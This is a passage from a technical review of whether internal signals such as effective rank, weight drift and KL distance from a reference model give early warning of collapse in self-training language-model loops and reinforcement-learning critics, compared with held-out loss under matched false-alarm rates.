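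The reported lead is the time shift that gives the best correlation between the index and the performance curve. This procedure always finds some lead. Most of the strongest configurations have a lead of exactly six epochs, which suggests that six was the longest shift tried. If the search covered shifts of one to six epochs, an index unrelated to performance would show an average lead of about 3.5 epochs. The third encoder, bert-base, shows a lead of about three epochs, and its correlations have the wrong sign. Averaged by layer, they range from +0.31 to +0.59, so a higher index tended to precede better performance. The shifted correlation was stronger than the same-epoch correlation in about two thirds of configurations for the two encoders with the expected sign, and in about half for bert-base.

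The index could be configured with five settings for the number of neighbours, six for the share of points to update, and four layers, and the best configurations are known only afterwards. Each component of the index is also standardised within its run. If this uses the mean and variation of the whole run, as the description suggests, an operator could not have computed the same index during training. In separate tests on embeddings of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), the index led IsoScore in 30% of experiments and roughly tied with it in another 40%. Kalinowski reports no false-alarm rate for healthy runs in either set of tests.

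### What a fair test needs

A convincing test has to define visible failure and set the alarm thresholds for the internal signal and the output check before the results are in. Both thresholds should give the same rate of false alarms on healthy runs, because any signal can be made to come first by giving it a more sensitive threshold. The output check should be the best one available that takes little compute, such as loss on held-out text.

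*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to this design, though it uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of a self-training loop. For each of three seeds, Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B normally for 300 steps on instructions and responses, then continued training from copies of that checkpoint. One copy trained as before and served as the healthy run. Of the others, one trained at 15 times the normal learning rate, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and one trained on mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate. Because all the copies start from the same checkpoint, the exact point where the damage begins is known.

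Wang set the thresholds on two seeds and tested them on the third, rotating through all three, which gave nine tests on damaged runs. The internal alarm combined several measures of the spectrum and responded to changes in either direction. It fired in all nine tests, 10 to 60 steps after the branch, but it fired before the held-out loss alarm in only one, by 10 steps, which was a single measurement interval. It also fired on at least one healthy run that was not used to set the thresholds. Held-out loss is a hard baseline to beat, and it needs no labels because the text itself contains the correct next token.

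*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) required every detector to have a false-alarm rate between 3% and 7% before comparing their warnings on data from stock markets and film recommendations. No detector met the requirement in either domain. The market data had 38 control periods, so only a detector with exactly two false alarms could qualify. Repeating this test in a self-training loop would take more healthy runs than any of these studies has. With five healthy runs, the observed false-alarm rate can only be a multiple of 20%.

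The measurements would also have to be much closer together. Mullett read values off the published curves of Shumailov and colleagues' model-collapse experiments and found that perplexity on held-out text rises sharply within a single generation. In such a loop, an internal signal recorded once per generation could at best reveal the damage at the same time as perplexity. Gupte and colleagues' design, which has a matched control, would be a good basis for the experiment if it were extended to include checkpoints within each generation and many seeds. Researchers could then test whether effective rank on an anchor set changes before entropy and held-out loss do.

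## Does distance from a reference model signal damage?

A model's distance from its reference model shows how much it has changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Distance between output probabilities comes closest to tracking harm. In fine-tuning experiments, it was a better predictor of forgetting than distance between weights or activations. However, the distance that accompanies a given amount of harm varies so much between tasks that no single limit would work for all of them.

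### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

For small changes, an approximation links weight distance to output distance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use the form

KL ≈ ½ Σ Fₖ (Δθₖ)²,

where Δθₖ is the change in weight k and Fₖ is the sensitivity of the model's output probabilities to that weight. (This version ignores interactions between weights.) If a weight with a sensitivity of 100 moves by 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.5. If a weight with a sensitivity of 0.01 moves by 1, it is about 0.005. The second change is ten times larger as a weight distance, but its effect on the outputs is a hundred times smaller.

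A very large weight change can leave a model's outputs unaffected. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated some of the weight matrices in a four-billion-parameter language model without changing its outputs. A random rotation of a large matrix typically produces a relative weight distance of about 1.4, far more than ordinary fine-tuning.

At the other extreme, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few individual weights are critical to the language models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The largest weights in OLMo-1B have a magnitude of about 0.83. If a typical weight is about 0.02, deleting one of them changes the model by only 0.1% in relative weight distance. Size alone does not identify the critical weights, though, since deleting even larger weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm.

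Weight changes can also do damage that does not show up in the training loss. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained an image classifier to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, generated by a one-step attack. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a stronger ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the current weights. After the accuracy under attack had collapsed, moving along such a line removed 69–77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level.

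Pan attributes the collapse to weight drift, but the proposed safeguard tests robustness on validation images instead of measuring drift. When robustness drops, it resets the weights to their running average.

### Why a fixed limit eventually fails

Suppose each generation of a harmless loop moves the weights by 1% of the reference model's size, in a random direction. With millions of weights, random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the squared distances add up:

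distance after t generations ≈ 1% × √t.

The distance is 2% after four generations, 5% after 25 and 10% after 100. A limit of 5% would cause a false alarm at about generation 25, and doubling the limit would only postpone it to generation 100. If the steps vary in size, the variance of each weight is the sum of the squared step sizes, as *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out. Because chance differences average out over the many weights, every healthy run would cross the limit at nearly the same time, and the false-alarm rate would jump from almost 0% to almost 100% within a few generations.

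Real training is only roughly a random walk. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), the weights of image networks whose performance had levelled off kept moving when training resumed, and their squared distance from the starting point followed a power law in the number of steps. A random walk has an exponent of 1. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports movement faster than a random walk early in training, though the difference fades later. At an exponent of 1.2, the loop in the example would reach 5% at about generation 15.

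A network's weights can move away from a reference model without affecting its behaviour. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) describes an optimiser designed to limit changes in a network's outputs. The weights kept drifting after the outputs had largely settled. But growing distance can also accompany steady damage. In the Gaussian-mean loop of Xu and colleagues, the distance from the true mean is the error.

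Replacing the fixed reference with a running average would not remove the problem. In a random walk, the average of all positions has about a third of the variance of the latest position, so it drifts more slowly but still drifts. Pan argues that the average's squared drift shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but that is true of the average step, not the average position. In 4 of the 11 collapsed runs Pan examined, the running average collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs later.

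### Growing distance with shrinking steps

Distance from the reference model can keep growing while step drift falls towards zero. The table compares two loops that both start with a 1% step. The wandering loop takes equal steps in random directions. The settling loop always moves in the same direction, but each step is 20% smaller than the last.

| Generation | Wandering: step | Wandering: distance | Settling: step | Settling: distance |
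|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1% | 2.0% | 0.51% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.2% | 0.13% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 1% | 5.0% | 0.005% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.0% | almost 0 | 5.0% |

A loop that settles into a narrow state follows the second pattern. If a model answers "1" to a growing share of questions, each step changes the model less as that share approaches 100%, so step drift is lowest when the damage is greatest. This would explain why Zhang recorded shrinking steps in a loop that was getting worse.

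Healthy self-training loops also settle. *Context Collapse* analyses a linear-regression loop whose parameters converge if it keeps all its generated data and diverge if each round replaces the old data, so falling step drift indicates the healthier loop in that case. Liu and colleagues compare each checkpoint with both the base model and the previous stage. Together, these distances can show whether the model is still drifting or has settled, but only a check on its behaviour can show whether it has settled somewhere harmful.

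### Where fine-tuning moves the weights

The training method affects how far and in which directions the weights move. Zhu and colleagues compared published models before and after fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed example answers, left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards left 36% to 92% unchanged.

Much of that difference comes from bfloat16, a common low-precision format for storing weights, which rounds away small updates. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained in a more precise format and got equally good models without the sparsity. A count of changed weights therefore depends partly on the number format.

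Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ more clearly in how they affect the singular values of the weight matrices. Reinforcement learning left these values nearly unchanged and hardly rotated the leading directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The same difference appeared between two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that were equally good at mathematics, one trained by each method. A limit on spectral change set for supervised fine-tuning could therefore be far too loose for a loop that uses reinforcement learning.

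These models were mostly successful, so the comparison does not show what damage looks like. A further experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the direction of the updates matters. At higher learning rates, reinforcement learning often collapsed early with PiSSA, a fine-tuning method that concentrates updates on the leading directions. The same training was more stable with LoRA, a similar method without that focus.

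No published study appears to have tested weight drift as a warning signal in a self-training loop with healthy controls. Gupte and colleagues ran suitable controls but measured drift in activations, and Mullett derived warning signals for language-model loops from perplexity. Computing the weight distance for both series of models from Gupte and colleagues would be an easy first test, since it needs only the saved checkpoints.

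An alarm based on weight distance from a reference model may not work in every self-training loop. *Break Step* (2026) trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text in two ways, either restarting from the original model at each generation or carrying the weights forward. By generation 3, perplexity and phrase variety were about the same in both versions. Restarting keeps every model within one round of training of the original, so weight distance cannot build up across generations, but the damage still built up because the generated text carried it from one generation to the next.

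### Output distance and forgetting

The strongest evidence for any distance measure comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tested them on unrelated tasks. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

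To find out why, they ran a small experiment in which they trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The table shows the share of variation in lost clothing accuracy that each measure explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, reference model first | 0.96 |
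| KL, current model first | 0.93 |
| Output probabilities, total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, scaled by sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |

KL(p₀ ‖ p_t), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. Activation distance did worse because its relationship to forgetting differed between training methods. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, but it was compared with other measures only in the small network.

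An intervention by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the link between KL and forgetting. Among all the labellings that gave perfect accuracy on the digits, they calculated the one closest to the original model in KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A method equivalent to training a model on its own correct answers, a form of self-training, also kept both KL and forgetting low. But these are comparisons between training runs, so they do not show that KL rises before forgetting becomes visible.

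*Retaining by Doing* (2025) later found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for 27% of the variation in forgetting. The paper also compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning with Self-SFT, a single round of training on the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons, the model that had moved further in KL forgot less.

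The scale of KL also varied. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0% on other tasks at a KL of 3.0 after Self-SFT on multiple-choice questions. After reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, it lost only 0.9% at a KL of 34.9. A warning threshold of 10 would have flagged only the second run, which had the smaller loss.

The choice of text also matters. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, including navigation and medical questions. The usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, failed to prevent forgetting and made learning the new tasks harder. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

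B √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL per token on the old task, with the reference model first and its own responses as the text. This supports measuring KL on an anchor set that covers the abilities an operator wants to keep. The guarantee is loose, however. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 100 tokens and a KL of 0.01 per token, the bound allows a loss of 0.71. A large KL does not imply that any loss has occurred.

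### What happens without a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, β × KL(p ‖ p₀), that discourages the model from moving away from its reference. The best possible model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(answer) × exp(reward / β).

Two equally rewarded answers therefore keep their original ratio. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 20%, another 5%, and wrong answers 75%. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the ratio gives 80% and 20%, at a KL of 1.39. Giving the first answer 100% eliminates the rarer correct answer, but the KL is only slightly higher, at 1.61, so it is hard to tell from the size of the KL which of these happened.

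Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested how removing the penalty affects such ratios. Their models read sequences of symbols and earned a reward for choosing any symbol in the correct class. With a penalty weight of at least 0.04, small transformers kept their original preferences among the symbols in each class almost exactly. Without a penalty, they usually settled on one symbol per class, regardless of the preceding sequence.

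Without the penalty, two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, amplified their existing preferences ten to twenty times on a logarithmic scale, but neither collapsed onto a single choice. A tenfold amplification turns odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to 1, so a rare answer could still disappear in practice. These results challenge the argument in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning finds the closest successful model even without a penalty. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out that this argument uses KL with the current model first, whereas the evidence on forgetting often uses the opposite order.

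In the small transformers, the hidden states usually still contained the information that the model had stopped using. After supervised fine-tuning, simple classifiers could recover the part of that information relevant to the next token almost as well as before, but the model's choices were only 15% as sensitive to the ignored information as they had been originally. An activation measure that checks only whether information is still present would miss that change. The experiments use artificial sequences, so the size of the effect on ordinary tasks is unknown.

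Zhu and colleagues show that even without a penalty, clipping, a common limit on individual updates, bounds the KL of each step. It does not bound the total KL over many steps. By the earlier approximation, ten updates with a KL of 0.001 each add up to about 0.01 if their directions are unrelated, but to about 0.1 if they all point the same way.

A penalty on distance from the reference model also may not protect rare correct answers in a loop that rewards majority votes. At the optimum, the penalty preserves the reference model's probability ratios only between answers with equal rewards, and a correct minority answer gets no reward. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.04, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the majority answer by about 72 billion.

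## What does reinforcement learning show about rank loss as a warning?

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied rank loss as a warning sign since about 2020, longer than anyone has studied it in language-model loops. Many of their agents train on targets computed from their own earlier predictions, which is a kind of self-training loop. The networks are small, so a team can train hundreds and see which fail. In the largest such study, a fall in rank predicted failure fairly well, but a signal that takes less compute did just as well, and the share of inactive units was useless for predicting failure.

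### Value learning as a self-training loop

A value network, or critic, estimates how much reward an agent will go on to collect if it takes a given action in a given situation (a state). The true answer may take a whole game to arrive, so most critics train on a shortcut called bootstrapping:

target = reward now + γ × predicted value of the next state.

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1, and the prediction comes from an earlier copy of the same network. If γ is 0.99, the agent scores 1 point, and the earlier copy predicts a value of 50 for the next state, then the target is 50.5, of which 49.5 comes from the network's own prediction. The reward and the observed next state are the only outside information, so the closest language-model equivalent is a self-training loop that mixes in a little real data each round.

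*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) showed that the rank of a critic's last hidden layer falls under this kind of training. The paper defines "effective rank" as the number of leading singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum, so it isn't comparable with the entropy-based version. For singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, the paper's definition gives 3 and the entropy-based one gives 2.4. In critics trained on recordings of Atari games, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained in use.

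In the equivalent of a matched control, the critic trained on the rewards that actually followed instead of on its own predictions, and the rank did not collapse. When it trained on its own predictions, the rank fell even if the network restarted from random weights in every round. The targets alone can therefore carry the loss of rank from one round to the next, as the generated text did in *Break Step*.

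Their explanation extends the self-distillation theory of Mobahi and colleagues. In the simplest case, where every state leads back to itself, each component of the value function follows

new value = a × (reward + γ × old value),

where a is the shrinkage factor d / (d + c) from that theory. Take the same three components as before, with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1, and give each a reward of 1. With γ at 0.99, the first round produces values of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50. After many rounds they settle at 50, 9.1 and 1.0, although the correct value is 100 for all three. The reward keeps the weak component from vanishing, but the strong component's advantage over it grows from 2 to 1 to 50 to 1. In the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove only a downward trend, and the rank may rise in some rounds.

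### Does lower rank mean worse play?

In these experiments, scores generally dropped as rank fell, and the two often collapsed together, so rank is useful for diagnosis but gives no advance warning. A training penalty that kept the singular values more even improved DQN, a standard game-playing method, on all 16 games when it learned from recordings, with a median gain of 74.5%. But when DQN collected new data as it learned, the same penalty lowered its median score by 11.5%.

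In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found that the link between rank and scores depends on which training runs are compared. Within a narrow range of training settings, agents with higher rank scored better. Over a wide range, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. The correlation was strong in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and absent in networks with tanh units. Agents that only imitated the recorded play had much higher rank than DQN but lower scores. An extra training objective could prevent rank collapse if its weight was large enough, but the agents then played worse.

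The timing of a collapse also mattered. Rank first collapsed within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, without hurting the agent's performance. It then recovered as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some runs it collapsed again much later, often to 1, and the score often collapsed too. A simple alarm for low rank would have gone off during the harmless early collapse, which resembles the one Billa later found in language models. But the late collapse came with many dead units, which output zero for every input, and the early one with few.

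An operator could track both rank and dead units, but in tests by Gulcehre and colleagues, neither was reliable without knowing which stage of training the agents had reached. They used each measure to try to choose the best learning rate without testing the agents, and scored the choices by regret, the gap to the best available option. After 2 million updates, choosing by rank gave a regret of 0.24 and choosing by dead units gave 0.45. After 20 million, the regret was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units.

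### Inactive units

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) made inactive units a popular diagnostic. A unit's score is its average activation divided by the average for its layer, and the unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. In a layer that averages 2.0, a unit that averages 0.1 scores 0.05, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

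Changing targets seem to be the main cause of dormancy. In an image classifier, the share of dormant units fell during training when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the labels were reshuffled. Deleting the dormant units from a game-playing agent did not affect its score, but a network with many dormant units was worse than a fresh network at learning a new target. Dormancy may therefore be a better indicator of a network's ability to keep learning than of its current performance.

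The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that dormant units could be a main cause of lost learning ability or merely accompany it. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that in newer architectures, a unit's activation often does not reflect how well it can still learn.

### Gradual decline before a collapse

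Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, extended this work to PPO, a method that developers also use to train language models. PPO trains a policy network, which chooses the actions, on batches of its own play. The policy's rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight settings with simulated bodies. Representations deteriorated throughout training before they collapsed, which in principle left time for a warning.

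Scores collapsed in only three of the six games, so in at least two games the rank declined without a collapse. Those declines could be false alarms, or a collapse might have followed with more training. In Phoenix, PPO's standard settings led to a collapse only when Moalla and colleagues trained for twice as long. They did not set an alarm threshold, so their results give no false-alarm rate.

The collapsed policies had high entropy. Nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were dead, so the network gave the same near-random mix of actions in every state. An alarm based on falling entropy, like Zhang's, would not have detected this, but the problem could have been detected from the network's outputs alone by checking whether the action probabilities still varied between states.

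PPO is supposed to prevent sudden changes in the policy. Once the probability of a rewarded action in some state has risen by a set fraction, such as 10%, the data from that state stop pushing it up. Moalla and colleagues use a toy example to show how collapsed features defeat this limit. Suppose the last hidden layer represents each state s by a single number φ(s), and the agent has two possible actions. The probability of the first action is

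π(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u φ(s))),

where u is the difference between the two actions' output weights, which training adjusts. Let φ be 1 for state x and 3 for state y, and let the first action be the better one in both. If u starts at 0, both probabilities start at 50%, and the limit is 55%.

Training raises u in small steps. The probability in state y reaches 55% when u is 0.067, and data from y then stop raising u. But the probability in state x is only 51.7%, so data from x keep raising u until that probability also reaches 55%, at u = 0.20. By then the probability in y is 64.6%, a rise of 29% when the limit was 10%. If φ(y) were −1 instead, the two probabilities would always add up to 100%, so one could rise only if the other fell, even though both should rise according to the data. With a separate feature for each state, data from x would not affect the probability in y, and the limit would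 hold.

The features are fixed in this example, so it explains what low rank does to the policy but not why rank falls. In real runs, the policy broke the limit most severely around the collapse. While the rank was still high, Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between the rank and the size of the violations. The mechanism therefore explains why a collapse accelerates but does little to help predict one. A penalty on changes to the last hidden layer's inputs raised the rank and prevented collapse in two games. This is evidence that the representation plays a causal role, though the penalty may also restrain the policy in other ways.

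### Forecasting which runs will diverge

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of rank as a forecast. |Q| is the size of a critic's value estimates. The study covers 612 runs of two methods, SAC and TD3, on five simulated bodies. The critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation layers, and trained 2 to 16 times per step of simulated experience. These settings were a stress test, chosen to make failures common enough to study.

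A guard stopped and flagged any run in which the critic's training loss exceeded 100 million or its average value estimate exceeded 1 million. The loss limit triggered 155 of the 157 flags. Flags therefore record numerical explosions inside the critic rather than visible failures of the agent. In the main experiment with Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the flagged runs had a slightly higher median best score than the others (486 against 424).

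The forecasts cover two cases in which runs with identical settings had different outcomes depending on the random seed. By step 80,000, the guard had flagged 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 runs with Ant, a four-legged body. The other runs serve as matched controls, although value estimates were still rising near the end in 30 of the 33 unflagged Walker2d runs. Bu and colleagues read every signal at step 15,000, at least 18,000 steps before any flag.

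Each signal's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random flagged run above a random unflagged one. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Each run's forecast came from a model fitted to all the other runs.

| Signal at step 15,000 | AUC, Walker2d | AUC, Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth in value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Size of value estimates | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Rank drop after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
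| Eight statistics that exclude value estimates | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The rank drop did about as well as early growth, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The scores below 0.5 for inactive units come from the fitting method and do not mean that inactivity protects a run. Leaving out a flagged Walker2d run leaves 30 flagged runs among the remaining 63, while leaving out an unflagged one leaves 31, so a signal with no information gives flagged runs slightly lower forecasts. Without the fitting, the AUCs are 0.53 and 0.43, close to chance.

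None of this forecasts a loss of skill. When Bu and colleagues instead defined failure as a return (the total reward per episode) below half the run's best, eight Walker2d runs failed, and early growth did not predict which ones (AUC 0.43). The Ant forecasts are the most accurate, but no Ant run in that experiment ever had a positive return.

### Two kinds of rank drop

In most runs, the rank was highest before the critic began learning. It then dropped steeply and either levelled off or kept falling. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the critics' rank fell 59% to 69% from its untrained peak, but only 5% to 10% from its highest value after learning started. More than three quarters of their units were inactive. The guard flagged none of these runs, and at 16 updates per step the median return rose from about 25 to 425 by step 60,000.

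The forecasts also depended on the choice of baseline. For Walker2d, the AUC was 0.79 for the drop since learning began and 0.67 for the drop from the untrained peak. Even the better measure has no single danger level that applies across settings. At step 30,000, the median drop since learning began was 43% for Walker2d at 16 updates per step, where the guard flagged all ten runs, but 61% for Ant at two updates per step, where it flagged none of the six.

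The collapse may still have lowered returns in the HalfCheetah runs. Periodically resetting the critic led to a higher return at step 60,000 in all six pairs of runs, with a median of 1,229 against 506 without resets. The advantage was smaller and statistically uncertain over the whole period from step 20,000. One of four runs that continued to step 200,000 fell from a best return of 932 to −354 without the guard flagging it.

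To compare timing, Bu and colleagues examined 24 flagged runs, logged every 500 steps. They counted a signal as changed once it was at least three standard deviations from its baseline, which was taken early in the last 10,000 steps before the flag. The value estimates changed in all 24 runs, a median of 6,310 steps before the flag. The rank changed in only 14, a median of 500 steps after the value estimates did. That gap is a single logging interval and not statistically significant, so the two signals changed at about the same time in those runs. In the other ten, the rank either did not change or had fallen before the baseline period. The comparison included no healthy runs, so it cannot measure false alarms.

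### The growth-abort rule

Bu and colleagues turned the forecast into a rule that stops a run at step 15,000 if its value estimates are growing faster than a threshold rate. Stopping a failing run saves the steps it would have taken before the guard flagged it, but a mistaken stop loses the full 80,000 steps of a run that would have finished.

On Walker2d runs held out from the fitting, the rule made 22 correct stops and 6 wrong ones, and missed 9 flagged runs. The correct stops saved 924,109 steps and the wrong ones wasted 480,000. The net saving of 444,109 steps is 9.9% of the compute for all 64 runs, or about a third of what perfect foresight would have saved. A rule based on the rank drop saved almost as much on Walker2d (438,389 steps) but less on Ant (about 151,000 steps, compared with 247,000 for the first rule). The rank rule also requires a separate batch of inputs and a calculation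 of the singular values, whereas the first rule uses value estimates that the trainer already computes in every update. A rule based on inactive units wasted compute on both Walker2d and Ant.

The saving is sensitive to the threshold. Lowering the Walker2d threshold by 5% turned it into a loss, and applying Ant's threshold to Walker2d stopped 57 of the 64 runs. Calibration also required labelled runs, and the rule would need 584 further runs to save as much compute as those used. The saving is also calculated as if every flagged run were worthless. An operator who kept each run's best checkpoint would lose something with every stop, because the stopped runs had reached returns as good as those of the runs that continued.

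### From critics to language models

Agents with healthy internal measurements can still perform poorly. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Walker2d runs, one in each pair with layer normalisation and one without. Layer normalisation rescales each layer's values and is standard in language models. The guard flagged 17 of the plain runs and none of the normalised ones. Normalisation reduced the median share of inactive units from 83% to zero and the rank drop from about 25% to 5%. Yet in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the normalised agents achieved about a third of the return (85 against 252).

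The forecasts do not extend to every control network. With 256-unit layers and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged at 16 updates per step. For TD3, early growth had an AUC of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.86), so it may have predicted no better than chance.

Language models are even further removed from these experiments. Each critic has only about four million weights and starts from random values, while a language model usually enters a self-training loop after long training on human text, so it may not show the same steep drop in rank at the start of learning. A language model's probabilities also cannot grow without limit as value estimates can. The nearest equivalent may be the size of its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Bu and colleagues point to earlier work that used growing logits to forecast unstable training in Transformers, the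 architecture behind most language models. Recording logits takes little compute, so a test of rank in a language-model loop could include their size as a competing signal, along with entropy and held-out loss.

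## When does falling rank mean damage, and when does it not?

Falling rank is most informative when we compare runs of the same training method, especially if a collapsed representation would satisfy that method's objective. In language models, rank falls during both healthy and harmful training, and at least one severe failure could happen with almost no change in rank.

### Where rank predicts quality

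The best evidence for rank as a measure of quality comes from self-supervised vision, in which networks learn from unlabelled images. A typical method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. A network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same vector, but it would then be useless because it couldn't tell images apart. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR discourage this by also training the network to give different images dissimilar vectors.

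The push does not prevent dimensional collapse. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and examined the covariance of its 128-number output vectors. A number of the singular values had dropped to zero. Their analysis of linear networks gives two possible causes. One is that altering the images can create more variation in some directions than the images themselves have. In a one-layer network, the weights W change at the rate

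dW/dt = WX,

where X is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, minus a weighted covariance of the differences between altered copies. If the first is 1 and the second is 2 in some direction, X is −1 there, and the weights for that direction shrink exponentially.

The other cause needs at least two layers. Once the layers have lined up, a matching pair of singular values of size σ grows at a rate proportional to σ³. If X is 1 in both directions, a pair that starts at 0.5 grows to 2.2 while a pair that starts at 0.1 grows only to 0.102. In this case the network has barely begun to use the weak direction, rather than lost it, so low rank can be a sign of unfinished learning.

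Garrido and colleagues tested whether the rank of such networks predicts their usefulness, using 110 models from five training methods and 11 datasets. Within a method, models with higher rank generally classified images better. Choosing training settings by rank alone recovered most of the accuracy achieved by the usual label-based selection. High rank was necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient. A few models with full rank performed poorly, which is unsurprising because vectors of pure noise would also have full rank.

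The result depends on where the rank is measured. These networks consist of an encoder and a projector, and people keep only the encoder after training. Garrido and colleagues measured rank on the projector's output and accuracy on the encoder's. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), collapse appears in the projector's output but not in the encoder's. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, however, the encoder's output collapsed. Measuring rank at the wrong layer could therefore miss the collapse.

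Rank can also be a poor guide without the training loss. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) studied SimSiam, a method that does not push different images apart. Across 22 models, a collapse score based on the singular values explained 21% of the variation in accuracy and the loss explained 6%, but the two together explained 95%. This is because collapse lowers the loss by making vectors easier to predict, so a low loss can come from either good features or collapse. In their fit, a rise of 0.1 in the collapse score, which runs from 0.5 to 1, lowers accuracy by about 8 points unless the loss also falls by 0.075. They fitted and assessed the formula on the same 22 models, so it would probably predict accuracy somewhat less well on new ones.

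Among six small networks trained on different amounts of ImageNet, the one trained on 5% was the most accurate in a nearest-neighbour test, even though it had collapsed slightly. The one trained on 1% showed no collapse but was less accurate. An alarm triggered by any fall in rank would have flagged the most accurate network.

Li, Efros and Pathak also prevented the collapse by training on one portion of the data at a time. This raised accuracy from 30.0% to 44.5% in the small network, which had collapsed, but lowered it from 68.1% to 55.9% in a larger network that had not.

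In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-Supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found across 16 methods that longer training can make networks worse at tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image. To find the best checkpoint without labels, they combined effective dimensionality with a measure of how well the representation reflects the categories. So even in vision, effective dimensionality works better alongside a check that the dimensions are useful.

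The closest parallel in language models is probably self-training that rewards answers for matching the majority vote. A model that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward, just as a constant vector gives SimSiam the lowest possible loss. Training on text the model generates freely does not directly reward collapse in this way, so the vision results are weaker evidence about that kind of training.

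### Rank falls in healthy language models too

Li and colleagues found that rank falls, rises and falls again during normal pretraining of language models. It first collapses while the learning rate is ramping up, then expands two- to threefold as the model learns which short word sequences are common. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, happens during the second fall. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may go through further rises and falls late in training.

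They reproduced all three phases in a small linear model where some tokens are much more common than others and the hidden state has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. If either condition is missing, rank rises and levels off. Common tokens separate from one another first. When the rare tokens begin to separate, no dimensions are spare, so the model encodes them mostly along directions that are already strong. Rank then falls because the model is learning rare content, whereas in model collapse the model loses it.

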